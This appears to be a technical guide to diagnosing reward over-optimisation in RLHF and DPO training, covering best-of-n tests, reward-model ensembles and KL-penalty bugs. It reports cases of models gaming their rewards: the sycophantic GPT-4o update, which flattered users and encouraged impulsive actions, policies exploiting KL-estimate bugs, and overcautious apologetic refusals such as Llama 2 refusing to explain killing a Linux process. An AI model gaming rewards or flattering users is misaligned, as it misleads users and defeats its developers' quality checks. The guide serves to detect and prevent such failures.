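DPO trains directly on preference pairs, but it can over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

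For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak constraints, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so saving checkpoints only at the end of each pass would miss it. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

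For models of the same size, neither of the usual training metrics, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs, was clearly related to the win rate. An engineer therefore has to sample answers from the checkpoints and have them judged, although DPO itself never samples from the policy. Those samples are also needed to estimate the KL divergence.

The optimization verification test doesn't work with DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. Its averages over the two models' own answers are

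$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\hat r] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \geq 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \leq 0$$

The fine-tuned model always scores at least as high as the reference model on the reward model used in training, whether its answers are better or worse. The comparison therefore needs a separately trained reward model or human ratings.

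Rafailov and colleagues show that the probability of the preferred answers normally falls somewhat during DPO. The reference model has usually already trained on those answers, so almost any movement away from that model makes them less likely. In their experiments, the win rate improved as the probability began to fall and declined only after the probability had fallen further.

The DPO loss doesn't determine which answers receive the missing probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model. The preference data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so it is equally low for the probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The second policy almost always gives C, which no rater has judged. In a toy experiment with a small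 network and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Reading sampled answers is the most direct way to find such behaviour. Plotting answer length also helps, because the implicit reward followed length most closely in the smallest models and under the tightest KL constraints. Correcting for length changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the over-optimisation.

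### The reward model that favoured apologies

In the apology case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the reward model had already learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies before the policy's training began. The policy then learned to include apologies and kept doing so until the run collapsed. The paper gives no reward curve or count of apologies, so it doesn't show how early the problem was visible.

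To find such a pattern, an engineer could count common openings and phrases at every checkpoint, then use paired edits to test any that spread before quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tracks repeated patterns on held-out prompts in this way. Training on the reward model alone produced habits such as asking several questions in a row, which also appeared when the policy trained on longer conversations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives overly cautious replies that open with "I'm sorry" as one example of exploited rewards.

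Such a phrase can also come from the training data, so it doesn't prove over-optimisation. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and many people blamed too much RLHF. Lambert considers that inaccurate and points to the developers' guidelines for the training data. If the preference data favour refusals, the policy learns to refuse, and an earlier checkpoint would only refuse somewhat less often.

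The apology paper's remedy is to keep updating a small part of the reward model during the run, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a 22.6% win rate on a chat benchmark before training, 30.2% after ordinary training, and 38.2% with this method. Updating only the final scoring layer, without the activations, gave 31.8%. Since ordinary training already improved the model, the experiment doesn't show that the method can fix a run that ends below its base model.

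### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

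The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward's influence. A small change in the rewards' relative weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises the user-feedback reward by 0.5. If the feedback reward has a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. At a weight of 0.7, flattery raises the total by 0.05, so training starts to encourage it.

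Before the launch, offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked fine, and the small number of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user signals than to the testers' impressions and later called that decision wrong.

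The A/B tests were a poor check on this reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, and the same kind of rating had become part of the reward. If users rated flattery highly, reward and apparent quality would have risen together across checkpoints, and only a separate test of sycophancy would have shown the decline.

OpenAI has published no reward curves or checkpoint results for the update, so we can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint was free of the problem. It restored the previous release. Lambert suspects that the feedback signal overpowered the other rewards because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve. This is an informed guess, but it is a good reason to plot each reward separately.

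### A fault of the reward or of the optimisation?

Over-optimisation requires both errors in the reward and an optimiser that reaches them. Lambert relays John Schulman's list of three sources of error: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its training data, or the policy may have been trained too hard against it. Lambert says it is not yet known which of these causes the failures seen in practice.

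The shape of the quality curve gives a partial answer. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of quality, two-thirds of every gain in proxy reward is a real gain in quality, however long training continues. Noise of this kind makes quality improve less than the reward does, but never makes it fall. A decline in quality therefore points to a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main one is that the reward model applies a pattern from its training data to answers outside the range of that data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the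 training data, so the reward model still favors length when the policy writes answers far longer than any it was trained on.

The optimisation may be at fault, since the same reward model had already produced a better policy. A good early checkpoint shows that the reward ranks answers usefully near the base model, but the reward may still be unsound further away. Liu and colleagues describe methods that penalise answers whose reward estimates are less trustworthy.

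In practice, the height of the peak matters more than what is to blame. If the best checkpoint is good enough, the engineer can use it and treat its KL divergence as a limit for similar runs. If it beats the base model but isn't good enough, early stopping can't help further, and the reward has to improve. One option is to collect new comparisons of that checkpoint's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the checkpoint. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a given distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. In the worked example, two rounds would add about 0.75 at the distance of the original peak. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

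If no checkpoint beats the base model, not even an early one, a defect in the reward or the training loop is more likely than over-optimisation. To help determine which of the two is at fault, the engineer can plot quality against KL divergence for earlier runs that used the same reward model but different learning rates or KL penalties. If the curves coincide, quality depends on how far the policy has moved, which suggests a problem with the reward. If one run is much worse than another at the same divergence, its optimisation settings are probably the cause.

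The best checkpoint also depends on which quality the engineer measures. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Other checkpoints scored higher on chat benchmarks judged by language models, so a plot of the chat scores alone would have led to a different choice.

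## Replacing one component at a time

Every checkpoint of a run comes from the same reward model, trainer and starting policy, so comparing checkpoints can't fully separate their effects. The engineer can separate them by replacing one component and keeping the others fixed. Some replacements take a few GPU-hours and others need a complete new run, so the engineer should start with the ones that need the least compute.

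### Best-of-n sampling in place of training

Best-of-n sampling keeps the reward model and removes the training. It draws $n$ answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, so no learning rate, value model or KL penalty can spoil the result. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used it for this reason to compare four reward models, with up to 256 answers per prompt. The test takes four steps:

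1. Sample 64 answers from the base model to each of about 400 prompts, with the run's sampling settings.
2. Score them with the exact reward code from the run.
3. For $n$ = 1, 4, 16 and 64, pick the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.
4. Measure the quality of the picks independently of the reward model, with an answer key or with raters who compare each pick with a random base-model answer.

One pool of 64 answers serves every $n$. Using only the first four answers for $n = 4$ would waste the other 60, so *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, uses a better estimator. It averages over every possible set of $n$ answers from a pool of $N$:

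$$\hat q_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_{(i)}$$

Here $q_{(i)}$ is the quality of the answer with the $i$-th lowest score. For $n = 16$ and $N = 64$, the top-scoring answer gets a weight of 25% and the next one 19%. The estimator needs a quality measurement for most of the pool, so it suits tasks with an answer key. With human raters, judging one pick per prompt for each $n$ is cheaper.

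Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers without changing any weights, so it also has a KL divergence from the base model. Let $u$ be the share of base-model answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single base-model answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

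For $n = 16$, this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, for which the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, as with long open-ended answers, and loose for yes-or-no questions.

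They also show that the best of $n$ answers can beat a fresh base-model answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time by the reward model's own score:

| $n$ | KL bound (nats) | Highest win rate by the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

With long answers, the measured win rate should be close to this limit. A much lower figure points to tied scores, duplicate answers or a bug in the selection code.

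### Reading the best-of-n curve

If the reward model's top pick from $n$ base-model answers gets worse as $n$ grows, the reward model is misranking those answers. For example, raters might prefer the pick to a random base-model answer on 47% of 400 prompts for $n = 4$ and on 42% for $n = 16$. The 47% could be chance, but the 42% is clear evidence against the reward model. A better trainer would not fix this, because it would only find the bad answers faster.

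Quality may also rise up to $n = 16$ and fall at $n = 64$. In that case, the reward model ranks ordinary answers usefully but gives its highest scores to some bad ones. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation curves with this kind of rise and fall.

A flat curve may mean that the reward model carries no information or that the base model's answers hardly differ in quality. *RewardBench 2* tested for the second problem when choosing a model to generate answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference, so the experimenters used a weaker generator. An engineer with an answer key can calculate the room for improvement. If the base model is right 40% of the time and at least one of 16 answers is right for 75% of prompts, a perfect reward model would score 75%. A reward model that scores 55% gains 15 of the 35 possible percentage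 points.

If answer quality rises with $n$ in best-of-n sampling but the fine-tuned model is worse than its base, the reward model works on the base model's answers. The training may then be at fault, or the reward model may misjudge answers that best-of-n never reaches. If the fine-tuned model beats its base but falls short of best-of-n, that is not by itself a sign of a fault. In *WebGPT*, raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model brought only a slight improvement. *WebGPT* lists the need to tune hyperparameters as one possible reason.

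### Answers that best-of-n doesn't reach

Best-of-n sampling stays close to the base model, as measured by KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues optimized against one of their reward models with best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, and with three PPO policies, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Best-of-n would need almost 500 million answers per prompt to raise its KL bound to 19 nats.

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so it is fairer to match the two methods by proxy reward. If the best-of-64 answers average a reward of 2.1 and the fine-tuned model's answers average 1.8, best-of-n has tested the reward model at scores at least that high. If the fine-tuned model's answers average 3.5 instead, the test provides little evidence about the answers that earned those rewards.

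How far training moves a model beyond its base model's answers depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to write code that draws pictures, and estimates that the starting checkpoint would need about a million attempts per prompt to match what training achieved within 1,000 steps. The estimate extends fitted lines far beyond the data. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that training moved models much less far beyond their base models in physics and competition mathematics. By Yang's measure, trained models rarely solved problems that their base models could not. Even on physics problems that only the trained model had solved, nine of ten new steps in a random sample also appeared in the base model's answers.

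A reward model can also pass the best-of-n test and still train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the value of $n$. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the test can't reveal the low reward variance that slows policy optimisation.

### Testing best-of-n against PPO

*RewardBench 2* provides the best evidence on whether best-of-n results carry over to PPO. The researchers used 113 reward models to each pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and kept the best checkpoint for each.

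The appendix gives all three scores for each of the 17. Before PPO, the Tulu model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Reward model's starting checkpoint and data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, matching prompts (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
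| Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mixed data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mixed data | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matching prompts | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu, other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, other prompts | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

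The three Llama-based reward models picked the best answers in best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. PPO with the nine matching Tulu-based models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Although the same trainer worked well with other reward models, an engineer who had tried only the first Llama-based model would have seen excellent best-of-16 results and almost no gain from PPO, and might have blamed PPO.

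Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO columns is about 0.85, but most of it comes from the three models with flipped labels. Without them, it is about −0.5. Best-of-n therefore reliably detects a badly broken reward model, but it can't show which of several decent ones will work best with PPO.

*RewardBench 2* attributes the gap mainly to lineage, meaning the series of checkpoints a model descends from. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small mismatch seems to matter. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. The evidence is narrow, because all three mismatched reward models started from the same Llama checkpoint and trained the same policy. The mismatch mostly kept the policy from improving, and only the worst model with flipped labels left it far below its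 starting score.

A reward model can improve a policy from a different model family. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, a reward model from the InternLM family. PPO with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised a Llama model's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 and a Qwen model's from 55.0 to 60.9. However, POLAR compares each answer with a reference answer, so it has information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

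### Keeping the trainer and replacing the reward

A known-good reward tests the trainer separately from the reward model. The simplest kind is a program that checks something arbitrary, such as whether an answer has fewer than 100 words. The base model should already meet the target sometimes, so that the trainer has successes to reinforce.

With a known reward, the engineer can also calculate the best possible result. The highest value of the penalised objective for a prompt is

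$$J^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

If the base model meets the word limit 30% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$, then $J^* = 0.2 \log(0.7 + 0.3\, e^{5}) \approx 0.76$, compared with 0.30 before training. The best policy meets the limit 98% of the time, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 1.1 nats. A trainer that reaches 0.70 works, at least with a clear signal, but one that stays near 0.30 has a fault that a new reward model won't fix. The engineer should scale the test reward so that its spread within each prompt matches that of the learned reward, because a trainer may work with a strong signal but fail with a weak one.

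A mathematics benchmark is a less convincing test. Some studies report that reinforcement learning works even with inaccurate rewards, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage or Method?* that many of these results appear only when the model already does well on the task, as measured by pass@k. A higher score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the trainer is following the reward. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the reward.

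A trusted public reward model is a more realistic replacement. The POLAR paper compares several by using each to train the same policies with PPO. With InternLM2-Reward-20B, the Llama model's coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6, although its score on general tasks rose from 15.6 to 26.5. With WorldPM-72B, its coding score barely changed, at 70.9, and its general-task score rose to 21.4. Since PPO preserved the coding score with one reward model, the drop with the other probably came from the reward model.

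A failure with the trusted model is harder to interpret because of the lineage problem. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying the top leaderboard model's training recipe to the engineer's own starting checkpoint rather than simply using that model. A reward model with a different tokenizer also complicates the PPO code, which adds another possible source of error.

A synthetic set-up with a gold reward can show whether the trainer or the reward model's training is at fault. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an early example, in which a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter policy directly on the classifier. They also had the classifier label comparisons, trained reward models on those labels, and trained the policy on the reward models. With 20,000 to 60,000 labels, the learned reward worked nearly as well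 as the classifier.

The engineer relabels the run's preference pairs with a trusted reward model, trains a new reward model on those labels, and runs the trainer once with each reward model. If the run with the trusted model succeeds and the run with the new one fails, the preference pairs are too few or too narrow, or the reward model's training has a fault. If both runs fail, the trainer is the likely cause. If both succeed, the original labels are the next thing to check. The trusted model's labels are less noisy than human ones, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of theirs to imitate disagreement between raters.

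### Keeping the reward and replacing the trainer or the starting policy

The simplest alternative to PPO or GRPO is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n answers. The engineer samples 16 answers to each training prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the base model to reproduce it. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned on best-of-n answers. This method has no value model, clipping or advantage estimates. If it improves the model and PPO with the same reward makes it worse, the problem lies either in PPO or in the answers PPO reaches, which are further from the base model's.

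Changing the starting policy tests whether a reward function works only for the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in small simulated environments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward function together, using new comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improved. They then froze the reward function and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

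In one environment, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. With the longest training, most of the comparisons showed good running. The researchers think the reward function therefore learned too little about poor running, which is how a new policy starts.

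Something similar could happen when a team retrains its reward model during a run or adopts one that another team built for a different policy. Good results with the earlier policy don't show that the reward model suits a new one. The engineer can test this by freezing the final reward model and training again from the base model. The risk is probably smaller for language models, because fine-tuning starts from a capable model rather than from random behaviour. McKinney and colleagues also warn that the causes they found may not apply to more complex tasks.

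### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. If they agree on the base model's answers but disagree on the fine-tuned model's, fine-tuning may have moved the model toward answers that the preference data barely covers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretrained models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuning each in five separate runs. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. For the largest size on summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. During RLHF, their rankings of the policy's answers drifted further apart, especially when the KL penalty was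 weak.

The engineer can repeat this measurement with three to five reward models by computing the rank correlation between their scores for answers to the same prompt. Each model's average score for a prompt is arbitrary, so the engineer should subtract it before averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest.

Agreement doesn't show that the scores are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a simple decomposition. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

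$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. With five models and $\rho = 0.6$, the error of their average score has a variance of $0.68\sigma^2$, and the disagreement is $0.32\sigma^2$. Averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. If all the models made the same errors, disagreement would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

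No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all five reward models share. If they all give lists an extra 0.5 points, their scores are the same as if lists really were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure, such as human judgement or an answer key.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw such shared errors in practice. About 8% of answers in their helpful-dialogue data were lists. After RLHF, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. In summarisation, training with the ensemble doubled summary length.

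Ensembles still help when the errors differ. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n summarisation tests, summaries chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds won 90% of comparisons with the starting model's, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds, and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Coste and colleagues reported stronger results from five models with different fine-tuning seeds, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With PPO, these methods prevented over-optimisation at a KL coefficient of 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. However, their true reward was itself a reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, so Eisenstein's more cautious result is the better guide to a real run.

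If the trainer improves the model once an ensemble replaces the original reward model, errors specific to the original reward model probably caused the drop. If quality stays low, the cause is less clear, because the ensemble members may share the error or the trainer may be at fault. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased average.

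### A worked example

In this invented case, an engineer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, and raters prefer its answers to the base model's on only 40% of prompts. The engineer then tries six replacements. Percentages are win rates against the base model unless otherwise noted in the table.

The compute figures are estimates in GPU-hours. *RewardBench 2* reports 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, for a PPO run. The sampling estimates are scaled up from Coste and colleagues, who used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12.5 million answers with a smaller model.

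| Replacement | Result | Likely meaning | What the opposite result would suggest | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, 16 and 64 in place of training | 56%, 60%, 61% | The reward ranks the base model's answers usefully | A faulty reward model; skip the other tests and repair it | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-16 answers for 10,000 prompts | 57% | The reward can produce a better model | A fault in the shared training code or data | 60 |
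| A word-limit reward for a tenth of a run | Short answers rise from 30% to 95% | The trainer can raise a clear reward | A faulty training loop | 77 |
| Four more reward models with new seeds, for scoring only | Rank correlation of 0.75 on base-model answers and 0.45 on fine-tuned ones | The fine-tuned model's rewards depend on the reward model's seed | A bias that all the reward models share, or a fault elsewhere | 256 |
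| A new PPO seed and no other change | 42% | The failure is repeatable | An unstable run | 768 |
| The average of all five reward models in place of the original | 56% | Errors peculiar to the original reward model caused much of the drop | A shared bias, or a trainer that fails with learned rewards | 768 or more |

The first four tests use about 400 GPU-hours in total, roughly half as much as one PPO run, and their results already suggest that the problem is the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers. Each win rate also requires about 400 human comparisons.

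Replacing PPO with fine-tuning on best-of-16 answers repaired the model, and so did keeping PPO but replacing the reward model with an ensemble of five. Only the original combination failed, so the fault lies in the interaction between PPO and the original reward model. The engineer can release the best-of-16 model, or keep PPO with the ensemble and collect new preference labels for the answers on which the five reward models disagree most.

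## Checking the policy optimisation

If the reward model picks good answers in best-of-n sampling but training against it makes the model worse, the engineer has to check the training loop. The quickest check takes one batch. Before the first update, the policy, the reference model and the sampler all have the same weights, so the KL divergence should be zero, every PPO ratio should be 1, and the trainer should give each sampled token the same probability as the sampler did. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout because its random changes make token probabilities irreproducible, which distorts both the ratios and the KL penalty.

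### Negative KL divergence

A true KL divergence is never negative, but the logged value can be. Trainers estimate it by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers, which works only if the answers come from $\pi_\theta$ itself. If they come from a different distribution $q$, the average is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

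and this is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

Hugging Face names top-k sampling, which allows only the $k$ most probable tokens, as one cause of negative KL estimates. Suppose $k = 2$ and the reference model gives two tokens 45% each and all other tokens 10% together. The policy then shifts to 30% for each of the two and 40% for the rest, spread thinly. The sampler still picks only those two tokens, equally often, so the text doesn't change. But every sampled token now contributes $\log(0.30/0.45) = -0.41$ nats to the estimate, although the true divergence is +0.31 nats per token. Since the training reward is $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, a 100-token answer gains about 2 points of reward at $\beta = 0.05$. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning to raise the reward model's score.

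A minimum answer length has a similar effect. The sampler ignores the end-of-sequence token until the answer is long enough, so the policy can move probability onto that token and lower the probability of everything the sampler actually picks. (Hugging Face describes the opposite shift, towards a very low end-of-sequence probability, but that would make the estimate positive.)

A single batch can give a slightly negative KL estimate by chance. It is a warning sign if the average stays below zero and keeps falling while the total reward rises and the reward model's own score doesn't. To check whether the sampling settings are the cause, the engineer samples a few hundred answers from the same checkpoint with top-k, top-p and the minimum length switched off, as Hugging Face recommends for training, and recomputes the estimate. If it turns positive, the sampling settings were the cause.

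### KL estimators with the wrong gradient

A penalty can report the right KL divergence and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Let $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The gradient of the KL divergence is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

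Code that subtracts $\beta\ell$ from the reward follows this gradient. Other code adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiates it with the sampled answers held fixed. The three usual estimates are K1 $= \ell$, K2 $= \ell^2/2$ and K3 $= e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$. They multiply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by different amounts:

| Form of the penalty | Multiplier | Answer now 20 times as probable | Answer now a twentieth as probable |
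|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | $\ell$ | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K2 in the loss | $\ell$ | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| K3 in the loss | $1 - e^{-\ell}$ | 0.95 | −19 |

K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, follows the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The multiplier in that gradient never exceeds 1, so K3 penalises the policy only weakly for making a once-rare answer very common, as happens when a policy exploits a reward model. Verma says that nearly every GRPO implementation has this problem and advises putting K1 in the reward. Verma bases this advice on other researchers' experiments, since Verma's own runs used the KL terms the libraries provided.

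If the KL penalty is faulty, the divergence may keep climbing at a value of $\beta$ that should contain it. To test the penalty, the engineer can load a checkpoint that has already moved several nats from the starting model, set the reward to zero and train on the penalty alone. A working penalty brings the divergence back towards zero, while K1 in the loss lets it drift. The test doesn't detect K3 in the loss, because K3 reduces the reverse divergence, which is also zero when the two models match. The engineer has to read the code to find it. K3 also can't go negative, so it hides the negative estimates that bad sampling settings can otherwise produce.

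### Penalty strength and learning rate

A KL penalty that is too strong keeps the KL divergence near zero and the reward nearly flat. This can explain why a model failed to improve, but is unlikely to explain why it got worse. When the penalty is too weak, divergence and reward both climb while quality falls, as in over-optimisation. However, divergence can also rise in a healthy run. Lambert shows a healthy GRPO run with no penalty, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

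Published limits on the KL divergence are hard to compare because some programs add up the log ratios over an answer and others average them over its tokens. An average of 0.05 nats over 200 tokens is a sum of 10 nats. Hugging Face recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10, and Verma suggests a ceiling of about 0.5. The engineer has to find out which figure the log contains before applying either limit.

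Early RLHF code adjusted $\beta$ automatically to reach a target divergence. Lambert gives the rule:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The coefficient changes by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double and can't stop a sudden jump. Most recent recipes that keep a penalty use a small fixed $\beta$ instead. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out.

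A learning rate that is too high usually shows up as spikes in the gradient norm and jumps in KL divergence. The largest published sweep is in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which lists the best settings for sixteen training algorithms on three tasks. The best learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the lowest tried, in 33 of the 48 cases, so an even lower rate might have done better. It was never $10^{-5}$, the highest tried. The best KL coefficient was 0.05 in 17 cases, 0.1 in 16 and 0.3 in 15, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that weak KL penalties worked best.

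These values don't transfer between models. Huang and colleagues trained larger Pythia models successfully at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, thirty times the rate that performed best most often in the sweep. A more useful test is to restart from the last good checkpoint at a third of the learning rate and check whether quality is better at the same KL divergence.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the next token:

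$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and the average entropy $H$ fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. The effective number of choices per token is $e^H$, so it fell from about 1.5 to 1.03. The model's outputs shrank to about four tokens, and its answers to each prompt became identical, which gave GRPO no training signal.

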